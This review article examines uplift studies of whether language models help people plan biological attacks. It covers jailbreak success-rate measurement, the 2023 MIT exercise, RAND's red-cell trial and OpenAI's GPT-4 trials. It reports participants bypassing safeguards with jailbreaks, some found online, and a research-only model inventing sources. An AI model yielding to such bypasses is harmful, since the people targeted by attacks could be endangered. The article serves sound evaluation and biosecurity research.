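# Uplift studies: does unrestricted access to a language model raise the ability to do harm?

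## What an uplift study measures and why jailbreak research needs one

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with an AI system and how well comparable people do it without one. Researchers have run such studies on programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. Since 2023, researchers have also used this design to test whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, makes it easier for someone to do serious harm. Most of that work concerns biological weapons.

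The question matters because the safeguards on these models can be bypassed. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and some add safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block any that look dangerous. A jailbreak is an input meant to make the model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. People who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to bypass the safeguards produces an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model.

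A jailbreak's success rate measures how often it gets a model to comply with harmful requests, not how much the model's answers help someone do harm. Even as a measure of compliance, a reported rate of 90% is less reliable than it looks.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them). A keyword judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave one attack a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were gave the same attack 2.7%. When the team read 50 of the final replies from one model, 31 only restated the request without answering it. Averaged over all eight attacks, the two judges' success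 rates were 68.3% and 26.8%. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong.

The number of attempts also matters. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one such answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took the figure 392 from a published comparison that credited one method with its best result out of 392 tries and gave its rival a single try. They also examined the ten requests filed under political activities in a widely used test set of harmful requests, and found that only one clearly violated the policy in question.

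Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks which get past a model's refusal training tend to make the model less capable, so jailbroken answers may be worse and provide less uplift.

### The missing comparison

Even if the judge is perfect and every answer it flags is accurate and dangerous, the measurement does not show whether a person could understand those answers and get further with them than with a search engine.

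Early doubts about AI biorisk rested on the idea that chatbots could only pass on what search engines already offered, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. In the same article, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, answers that typing a question and getting everything synthesised is starkly different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Both views are plausible, and counting refusals cannot show which is right. In 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* still called it an open question whether language models taught dual-use topics (those useful for both legitimate research and harm) better than search engines did.

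Uplift, which the sceptics wanted measured, is how much better people do with a model than comparable people do without it. Organisations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has meant the change in performance from one model version to the next.

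Uplift is one component of marginal risk, which also depends on factors such as how many people attempt harm and what obstacles they face afterwards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge the risks of openness.

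Under this definition, uplift depends on what the model is compared with. A new open-weight model might add a lot to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what an existing chatbot offers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes risk beyond what is "already within reach", a baseline that keeps growing. If researchers compare each new model with last year's tools, each increase in risk can look small even as the total keeps growing.

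### The parts of an uplift study

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one of the studies were randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the model. The groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, so a large gap in their results at the end probably comes from the model.

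**Who takes part.** Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals and sometimes experts in the field as stand-ins. Many studies use novices, people with little or no training in the field tested, though the exact definition varies by study. Stand-ins have different motives from attackers and usually less time. Experience with chatbots also matters. One interviewee expected little uplift in a person who had never used one, and possibly much more in the same person six months later.

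**What the comparison group may use.** In misuse studies, the comparison group is usually internet-only, meaning its members may search the web but may not use a language model. Any AI help the group gets raises its scores and makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Such help is hard to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Some researchers therefore limit the group to something like the online resources of 2023.

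Uplift studies differ in what they score. The cheapest option is to score answers to a set of questions with known answers. In a plan-rating trial, experts score written plans that nobody carries out. In a bench trial, participants do physical laboratory work on harmless stand-in tasks. A person can answer questions well and plan badly, or plan well and fail at the bench, so a result at one level does not show what would happen at another. One of Paskov's interviewees also pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule it out on routes nobody studied.

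Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may change how they work. Graders, however, can work blind, without knowing which group produced each plan. This protects against bias from graders who expect AI to help. It protects less well against graders who reward fluent, wordy text for its polish, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines* also lists.

### What "unrestricted access" can mean

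Uplift studies use four kinds of model access, which differ in what can still stop a harmful request. People often cite the studies as if every participant had used a model without limits.

| Access | Safeguards still on | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, with permission to jailbreak it | Refusal training, plus any classifiers the developer runs | The score mixes what the model knows with how good participants are at getting it to answer |
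| Safety classifiers off, refusal training intact | Refusal training | The model may still decline, or answer in part |
| Helpful-only model: a developer's internal version without training to refuse harmful requests | None in the model itself | Outsiders can rarely repeat the study, because the developer controls access |
| Open-weight model with refusals removed | None | The alteration may change the quality of the answers, and stronger closed models may exist |

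The distinction matters most when a study finds no uplift. If participants had a public model and did no better than the internet-only group, the model may have been unable to help, or it may have refused to. Using a helpful-only model removes that ambiguity. It also comes close to what an attacker would get from a perfect jailbreak, one that always worked and didn't make the answers worse, so it is the natural test for a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

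Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, and that its developer can neither recall the copies nor monitor what people do with them. A trial that leaves the refusals in place therefore tests the model under a restriction that a determined user can remove.

Access can also change during a study. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had planned an experiment around a public model. After an update, the model refused far more often, and the earlier version was no longer available.

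### Reading the numbers

In a hypothetical trial, 10% of participants complete the task without the model and 20% complete it with the model. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is 2, and the difference is 10 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same risk ratio, but the difference is only 1 percentage point. When few people succeed unaided, even a small gain can produce a large ratio, so a ratio is best read alongside the two underlying rates.

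Suppose each group had 20 people. The result would then be four successes against two, and the effect might have vanished if two people had slept badly.

Statisticians express this doubt in two common ways. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model in fact made no difference. For four against two it is about 0.66, so a useless model would produce a gap of this size, in one direction or the other, roughly two times in three. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the *p*-value falls below 0.05. (It is not the probability that the model is useless, though people often read it that way.)

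A confidence interval is usually more informative. It gives a range of true effects that fit the data, and if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. In the trial with 20 people per group, the interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +32 points, so the model might have lowered performance somewhat or raised it a great deal. With 200 people per group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 3 and 17 points, the interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.3, and the *p*-value drops to about 0.005. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, so even this result is borderline.

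Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a model doubles success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 20 people per group will find a significant difference only about one time in ten. Reaching the usual target of 80% power takes around 200 people per group. The median study discussed in Paskov's interviews had 110 participants in all. Split into two equal groups, a study of that size would detect this doubling less than a third of the time. The comparison is rough, because studies that grade work on a scale often need fewer people than studies that count successes. Still, a finding of "no significant uplift" in a small trial is weak evidence of no uplift, and the wider the confidence interval, the weaker the evidence.

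Small trials are still useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that no objective rule determines the best size for such a study, and that someone has to observe the participants directly whatever the size. Closely observing a dozen people can show where the model helped and where it misled them, even if the sample is too small to estimate a rate precisely.

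### The MIT classroom exercise of 2023

The work that brought the question to wide attention had none of these features. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group used a single computer to question GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots, including open-source ones.

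The chatbots had only their default safeguards, which did little to slow the students. They answered most questions freely, with an occasional warning against misuse. Two groups got past refusals with jailbreaks they found on the web, and the third group met no refusals. By the end of the hour, the groups had the names of candidate agents and an outline of how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

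The exercise is decent evidence about the safeguards. If three groups of students can get answers in an hour, the refusal training of early 2023 was not working as its developers hoped. The conclusion about access needs much more evidence. No group worked with a search engine alone, so nobody knows how far one would have got in the same hour. The students could also consult search engines on their own devices while they questioned the chatbots, and they had already heard experts discuss biological risk. The findings came from the groups' own reports at the end of class, and nobody scored their work blind.

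Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called it a "qualitative classroom exercise", without pre-registration or detailed records, and wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through the process of reliably causing a pandemic. Some coverage was less careful. The Decoder's headline was *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, though no student had created anything. The exercise showed what chatbots in 2023 would tell a persistent beginner. To learn what those answers added, researchers had to give the same task to people without a chatbot, as a team at RAND, an American policy research institute, later did.

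## The RAND exercise: planning a biological attack with and without a language model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack planning with and without a language model, which the MIT exercise had not done. Teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, a kind of role-play that security analysts call red-teaming. Some teams had a language model and the internet, others had only the internet, and experts scored the written plans.

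On average, plans written with a model scored slightly lower than plans written without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is hard to interpret because the comparison included only twelve plans and one of the two models refused many of its users' detailed questions.

### Twelve cells and four scenarios

Each of the four scenarios specified the attacker's aims, the location, the target population and the available resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company.

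The main comparison used twelve three-person teams, which Mouton and colleagues call red cells. Three cells worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a model labelled LLM B. Each cell received its scenario and kind of access at random. Mouton and colleagues withheld the models' names so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products.

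Each cell had seven calendar weeks, and each of its three members could spend up to 80 hours, for a total of up to 240 hours on a plan, compared with one hour for the MIT students. Cells could use only English-language sources, and could not use printed material or the dark web. Those with access to a model used it through a custom chat interface.

All the participants were researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific (counting the extra cells described below). The suggested mix for a red cell was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with experience of language models. Few real groups would start with that combination, so the trial measured uplift for a fairly capable small team. A beginner working alone might gain much more from a model, or might fail to use it at all.

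Mouton and colleagues added three cells with other backgrounds, all working on the third scenario with a model. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models; one used LLM A and the other LLM B. A "black" cell knew language models very well, including how to jailbreak them, but lacked a background in biology or operations. It used LLM B, and joined because the red cells were struggling to get useful help. No internet-only cell had either of these backgrounds, so the results from the extra cells cannot show how much the model contributed.

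### How the experts scored the plans

Eight adjudicators judged the plans, four with expertise in biology and four in security. The biologists scored biological feasibility and the security experts scored operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (no flaws). Scores of 1 to 3 marked a plan as untenable, 4 to 6 as problematic and 7 to 9 as satisfactory.

The adjudicators first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, whoever had scored it lowest explained why, then whoever had scored it highest did the same, and then the others added what was missing. After the discussion everyone submitted a final score. Two of the eight adjudicators worked at RAND and two had ties to Gryphon Scientific, the organisations that supplied the participants. Mouton and colleagues do not report whether the adjudicators knew which cells had used a model.

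The main measure, viability, combines the two kinds of feasibility in a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 2 for biology and 6 for operations has a viability of √12, or about 3.5, while a plain average would give it 4. The formula penalises unbalanced plans because an attack needs both parts to work. In the third scenario, the red cell that used LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, half a point below its plain average.

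Across the whole trial, though, the choice of formula makes little difference. Using plain averages calculated from the published scores, cells with a model scored about 0.22 points lower than internet-only cells, the same gap as with the geometric mean.

### What the scores were

Every number in this table except the means is the viability of a single plan.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
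|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the internet-only cells. The difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.64). The LLM A cells scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (*p* = 0.87), and the LLM B cells 0.56 points lower (*p* = 0.25). No plan in either group came near the satisfactory range.

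*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 15 cells and a *p*-value of 0.64 for the trial, but that *p*-value comes from the 12 red cells alone.

Cells using LLM A scored lower than the internet-only cells on the biological component of viability (3.63 against 4.13) but higher on the operational component (3.94 against 3.06). LLM B's cells scored lower on both. LLM A's operational gain of 0.88 points was the only gain for either model, and its *p*-value was 0.14. Mouton and colleagues point out that, with two models and two kinds of feasibility, one gain in four comparisons could be luck. The chat logs contained no conclusive evidence that the gain came from LLM A's answers.

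The extra cells produced the most extreme scores. The crimson cells scored 2.12 with LLM A, the third-lowest of all 15 plans, and 1.25 with LLM B, the lowest. Access to a model clearly did not make them competent planners. They might have done even worse without it, but the study's design gives no way to tell.

The black cell's plan scored 5.24, the highest in the exercise. Because the cell started and finished late, only four adjudicators scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would lower its score to about 4.7, still the highest in its scenario but second overall.

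Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs, talked to the black cell and concluded that it had worked out the biology mostly by reading the academic literature carefully and interpreting it well, and that it had not relied on jailbreaks or the model for the central parts of its operational plan. They therefore did not attribute its score to jailbreaking.

### What the models refused

Both models had their safeguards on, but the cells were allowed to bypass them. Every cell received a short introduction to using an AI assistant, which included guidance on jailbreaking. How well this worked depended on the model.

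LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to the web. One cell said it was "hard to even use as a research assistant". Another jailbroke it and got some information, but found the answers vague on points that were public online. A third thought the model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature.

LLM B answered more readily. One cell said it could easily get past the safeguards, and another found that the model would eventually answer, sometimes after four or five attempts. Users complained that LLM B was slow, giving useful material in small pieces, and unreliable, so they had to check its answers. The cell that used LLM B in the first scenario was generally pleased with it and said it had obtained the information it needed, but the cell's plan scored 1.98, the lowest of any red cell.

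The trial did not test unrestricted access, although some people described it that way. When RAND released preliminary findings in October 2023, Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) reported that experts had queried an "uncensored" model. Mouton and colleagues state that they did not examine models without guardrails or fine-tuned models (models trained further, which can remove refusals). They add that such models might be less capable.

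The scores of LLM A's cells cannot show whether the model lacked useful information or refused to give it. LLM B's cells got answers and still did no better than the internet-only cells, which is some evidence that the model had little to add. A trial with a helpful-only model would have given stronger evidence, because LLM B's cells spent part of their limited hours working around the model's refusals, and Souly and colleagues found that jailbroken answers can be worse than those given without a jailbreak.

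An attacker using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would have saved those hours. This trial could not show whether the answers would have been any better, which depends on the knowledge in the 2023 models.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The trial involved 45 people, but each cell wrote only one plan, so the main comparison rests on twelve plans. Four of them came from cells that had only the internet.

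The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points, so the models may have made plans worse or better. Comparing cells only within their own scenario widens the interval to between −1.4 and +1.0, because there are just four scenarios.

The separate interval for LLM B runs from about −1.6 to +0.5, which is evidence against a large benefit. The interval for LLM A, the model that refused more, runs from about −1.8 to +2.0, so the trial cannot rule out a gain of two points. A gain of that size would have raised the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 5.5, from serious flaws to fairly modest ones.

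Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. An observed gap of roughly that size would have brought the *p*-value below 0.05. But if a model really improved plans by one point, the observed gap would fall short of that threshold about half the time by chance. The true gain would have had to be around 1.4 points for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of a significant result.

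They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but the published scores suggest it would need to be about sixteen times as large.

The results are so imprecise because the cells differed so much from one another. Mouton and colleagues say that differences in approach, background, skills and focus probably mattered far more than access to a model. In the third scenario, for example, the three cells that used LLM B scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. These scores span about four points even though the task and model were the same, though the black cell's score came from the shorter process.

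With so few cells, one unusual team can also shift the overall result. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, which no other cell did, and it had the lowest viability of the four internet-only cells. The cells with a model trail by 0.22 points overall, but by 0.56 without the fourth scenario and by almost nothing without the first.

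Mouton and colleagues offer three further reasons why the trial might have found no difference. The participants may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, and the design may have kept anyone from producing a realistic plan. Either could hide a real effect. The third possibility is that biological attacks are simply very hard to plan. In support they cite a database of terrorist incidents in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon. (That is about 0.02%; the published report gives 0.0001%.)

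The low scores fit this last explanation. If 240 hours of work by a mixed team of researchers produces a plan that experts consider untenable or problematic, the task may be too hard for the team whatever tools it has. But the rarity of past biological attacks is a poor guide to what language models might change, since almost all of those attacks happened before the models existed.

In their key findings, Mouton and colleagues go further and say that planning a biological attack lies beyond the "capability frontier" of the models as assistants. The comparison alone does not establish this, because the trial could easily have missed a gain of a full point. It shows that the models did not transform the plans, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. Mouton and colleagues also found nothing in the chat logs that gave a cell a meaningful advantage, which gives the claim some additional support.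 They also suggest why a model might make plans worse. In an earlier experiment, management consultants who used a language model did much better on tasks within its abilities, but were 19% less likely to reach the right answer on a task outside them.

### "Unfortunate outputs"

The logs contained answers that most readers would find alarming. Mouton and colleagues call these "unfortunate outputs", meaning that they were potentially problematic or contained inappropriate material. They reserve "harmful" for outputs that could substantially increase the risk an attacker poses, and they found none.

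Mouton and colleagues describe four of the more troubling outputs. One appeared only after a jailbreak, another required no sophisticated technique, and a third contained an apparent technical error. For each of the four, they found comparable information in public sources such as government health pages, academic journals and popular media. They concluded that the outputs were not evidence of added risk.

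A standard jailbreak test would probably have counted all four as successes. Mouton and colleagues asked whether the answer gave an attacker something useful that was not already easy to get, which is closer to a test of marginal risk.

The argument depends on what counts as within easy reach. Götting argues that bringing pieces of information together is itself a form of help, which can't be measured by checking whether each piece exists online. The plan scores can be used to test for this help, because a cell that found its information faster or organised it better should have written a better plan. The scores show no such benefit, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

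### How the null result travelled

The preliminary report of October 2023 contained no scores. Mouton and colleagues wrote that AI could generate concerning text and left the operational impact to later research. Press coverage described a roadmap for an attack, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, criticized the report. According to DailyAI, he said it oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon. He acknowledged that a model might save someone a little search time, but asked whether that person would know how to do the hard laboratory work.

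The final report reversed the tone of the coverage. RAND titled its press release *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*, and DailyAI wrote that the report confirmed LeCun's view. It confirmed that view only in part, because the trial is relevant to his remark about searching but not to the obstacle he considered decisive. Nobody in the trial did any laboratory work.

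Summaries of the study also worded its result more strongly than the body of the report did. In the body, Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The abstract that RAND published says that the models did not measurably change the risk of an attack. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), an item in its newsletter for policy readers, says the results suggest that today's models "do not increase the operational risk". Lizka (2024) reported the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online community where many people worry about this risk, in a post titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. The post describes the design accurately and notes how much the composition of the cells mattered,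 but its title overstates what the trial showed.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the conclusion about risk might be overstated, since the trial had tested only the ability to write a plan. He correctly noted that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants, but this would not have supported the case for uplift, because plans written with a model scored lower overall. More convincingly, he objected that without the models' names, nobody can relate the result to the features of a particular model or compare it with later ones. He also objected that a single score may not show why a plan failed, so two plans with the same score might need very different amounts of help to become dangerous. Mouton and colleagues had raised a similar problem and proposed scoring plans on more detailed criteria.

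*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a later review, counted the trial among several that found no significant uplift. It noted that every group with a model also had the internet, so the trial does not show how people would do with a model alone. This gap matters little for judging misuse, since a real attacker would have both.

The greater limit on the result today is its age, since the cells used models available in the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far those models fell short, and said it was an open question whether the next generation would close the gap. RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that newer models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Later trials have had mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology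 Tasks* (2026) found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices at the laboratory bench, where the result was less certain, and had too few participants to detect moderate effects.

Within days of RAND's final report, OpenAI published a trial that addressed the exercise's two main weaknesses, its small size and its restricted models. The trial had 100 participants, some of whom used a version of GPT-4 that was unavailable to the public.

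## OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with biologists and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared 50 people who had GPT-4 and the internet with 50 who had only the internet. On average, the people with GPT-4 gave somewhat more accurate answers to questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". Critics replied that OpenAI's statistical analysis had hidden a real effect.

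The critics are right about the main statistical point. But the larger gain came from biologists using a model that did not refuse. No student had that model, so the trial cannot show how unrestricted access would affect someone with less training.

### Who had which model

Half the participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the rest were students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from them about students in general.

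Within each half, chance decided who got a model. Gains are in points on a 10-point scale.

| Participants | Comparison group | Group with a model | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | 25 with the internet only | 25 with the internet and a research-only GPT-4 that answers without refusing | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 50 students | 25 with the internet only | 25 with the internet and standard GPT-4, refusal training intact | 0.25 | 0.41 |

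The research-only version was in effect a helpful-only model. OpenAI restricted it to vetted experts, who worked at a secure site without their phones. Everyone with access to either version received training that covered common jailbreaks, so the students could try to get past the model's refusals. Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web or run code.

Participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours. All but two finished in time, and the median time was about three hours. Participants in the internet-only groups could be disqualified for using generative AI, including the AI features built into search engines.

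### Five tasks and five measures

Gryphon Scientific, which had also supplied participants for the RAND exercise, wrote one task for each of five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Walsh says the trial used a single scenario, which does not match OpenAI's account. Every task had a known correct answer, which made the trial more like an exam than like the open-ended planning at RAND.

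OpenAI measured the accuracy, completeness and innovation of participants' answers, the time taken, and how difficult participants found each task. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, completeness meant including the practical details needed to carry them out, and innovation meant containing new approaches. An outside expert with a doctorate in virology scored these three measures from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used a model, and a second expert checked the scores.

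In the accuracy scoring, participants who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule is sensible because an early failure blocks later steps in practice, but participants can lose many points for a single omission, which makes a model's effect harder to detect.

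### What the scores showed

Both experts and students were more accurate with GPT-4 on almost every task. On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran.

The gain in completeness is harder to trust than the gain in accuracy. Participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but OpenAI pointed out that people searching the web do not always write down everything they find. The model may therefore have changed how much participants recorded more than how much they knew, and blind grading does not remove this problem.

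GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because well-known methods were enough to answer the questions. OpenAI concluded from the search histories that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and that a lack of access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

A small but noticeable share of the participants given GPT-4 never used it, so the trial measured the effect of offering people a model, which may be smaller than the effect of using one.

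Average scores do not show whether anyone did well enough to be worrying. In principle, only a 10 meant that a participant had described a step successfully, but OpenAI considered a score of 8 or more concerning. On almost all the tasks, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, though again no difference was significant.

On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but the *p*-value is about 0.35. OpenAI also acknowledged that nobody knew what score on such a test would correspond to a meaningful increase in real-world danger.

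### Did the correction hide a real effect?

OpenAI tested each of the five measures on each of the five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of them would be statistically significant by chance even if the model gave no help.

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. If all 50 comparisons count, a result needs a *p*-value below 0.001 to be significant.

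This protection greatly reduces statistical power. With 25 people per group and a threshold of 0.05, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). At a threshold of 0.001, the gain must be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

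OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, based his objection on this footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a prior hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test.

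Marcus's argument is stronger. Total accuracy was the natural main outcome, so it needed no correction for dozens of narrower comparisons. Those comparisons also overlap because the same people did all five tasks, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary.

The correction was also poorly suited to the trial's purpose. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would warn it when a model became dangerous, and for that purpose missing a real danger is worse than raising an occasional false alarm. OpenAI made much the same point, writing that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while in this field false negatives may do far more harm.

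Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But coin flips are independent, and these results were not. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on every task. A colleague of his made the same mistake in predicting that an analysis combining the results would be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons pointed the same way.

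The result in the footnote is also less impressive than the word "significant" suggests, because OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. A result that just passes such a test at 0.05 would have a *p*-value of about 0.10 in the more common two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction.

OpenAI did not specify whether the footnote referred to experts, students or both groups combined. If it referred to the experts, the 95% confidence interval for their gain of 0.88 points can be no wider than about −0.2 to +1.9. If the students' scores varied as much as the experts', the interval for their gain of 0.25 could run from about −0.8 to +1.3.

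The experts therefore probably benefited, though by how much is very uncertain, and the students may or may not have benefited. "At most a mild uplift" overstates what the trial established, because the data could also fit a gain of nearly two points out of ten. OpenAI was more careful when it wrote in its discussion of the results that the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". Marcus proposed a better test, with more experts and a single analysis that researchers commit to before seeing the data.

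The milder summary has lasted. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published more than two and a half years later, reports that the trial found at most a mild, non-significant uplift from GPT-4. Its one-sentence summary of the trial does not mention that only the experts had a version without refusals.

### Expertise or the unrestricted model?

The experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students'. This may be because experts get more out of a model, or because their model answered every question.

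The first explanation has some support. OpenAI used a model to read ten responses from each group and found that the experts asked more detailed questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The second also has support. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards, time they could have spent on the tasks. A search for typical refusal phrases found them in 30 student conversations, about 10% of the total, and in 3 expert conversations, about 1%. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to classify the responses instead, the gap was much smaller, with 28 problems among the students and 17 among the experts. Both counts include some technical errors.

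The research-only model also wrote longer lists, gave more figures and was more likely to cite sources, some of which it had made up. So the two groups may have received different answers even when standard GPT-4 did not refuse.

The trial cannot separate these explanations because no students used the research-only model and no experts used the standard one. OpenAI kept the research-only model from students for security reasons. The groups also differed in their experience with chatbots, since about half the students used language models every day and very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no sign that this affected accuracy, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

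The two gains differ by only 0.63 points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of 25.

OpenAI later ran a trial with the missing combinations and described it in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on tests of that model. Experts and novices answered questions about the same five stages. OpenAI randomly assigned each person to use the internet, standard GPT-4o or a research-only version that did not refuse. Comparing the two versions among experts and among novices would show how much the refusals mattered, and whether they mattered more for novices.

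OpenAI presented the pass rates in a chart but did not discuss in the text how removing the refusals had changed them. A forum post titled *GPT-4o system card* observed that the chart showed a clear boost from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not pointed out. It also noted that novices scored about as well as experts, which its author found puzzling. If a doctorate and laboratory experience make little difference to the scores, the questions may mostly test the ability to find and write up information. Higher scores would then be weak evidence that people had become better able to build anything.

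### From "Medium" to "High"

OpenAI classified GPT-4o as low risk in biology under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating dangerous capabilities. A month later, it gave a higher rating, "Medium", to o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

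Two tests with biologists supported that rating. Both used a version of the model without the additional safety training that OpenAI gave the public one. In one test, six biologists used the model for a week to answer long questions about biological threats. All six said it was significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they would not have found online.

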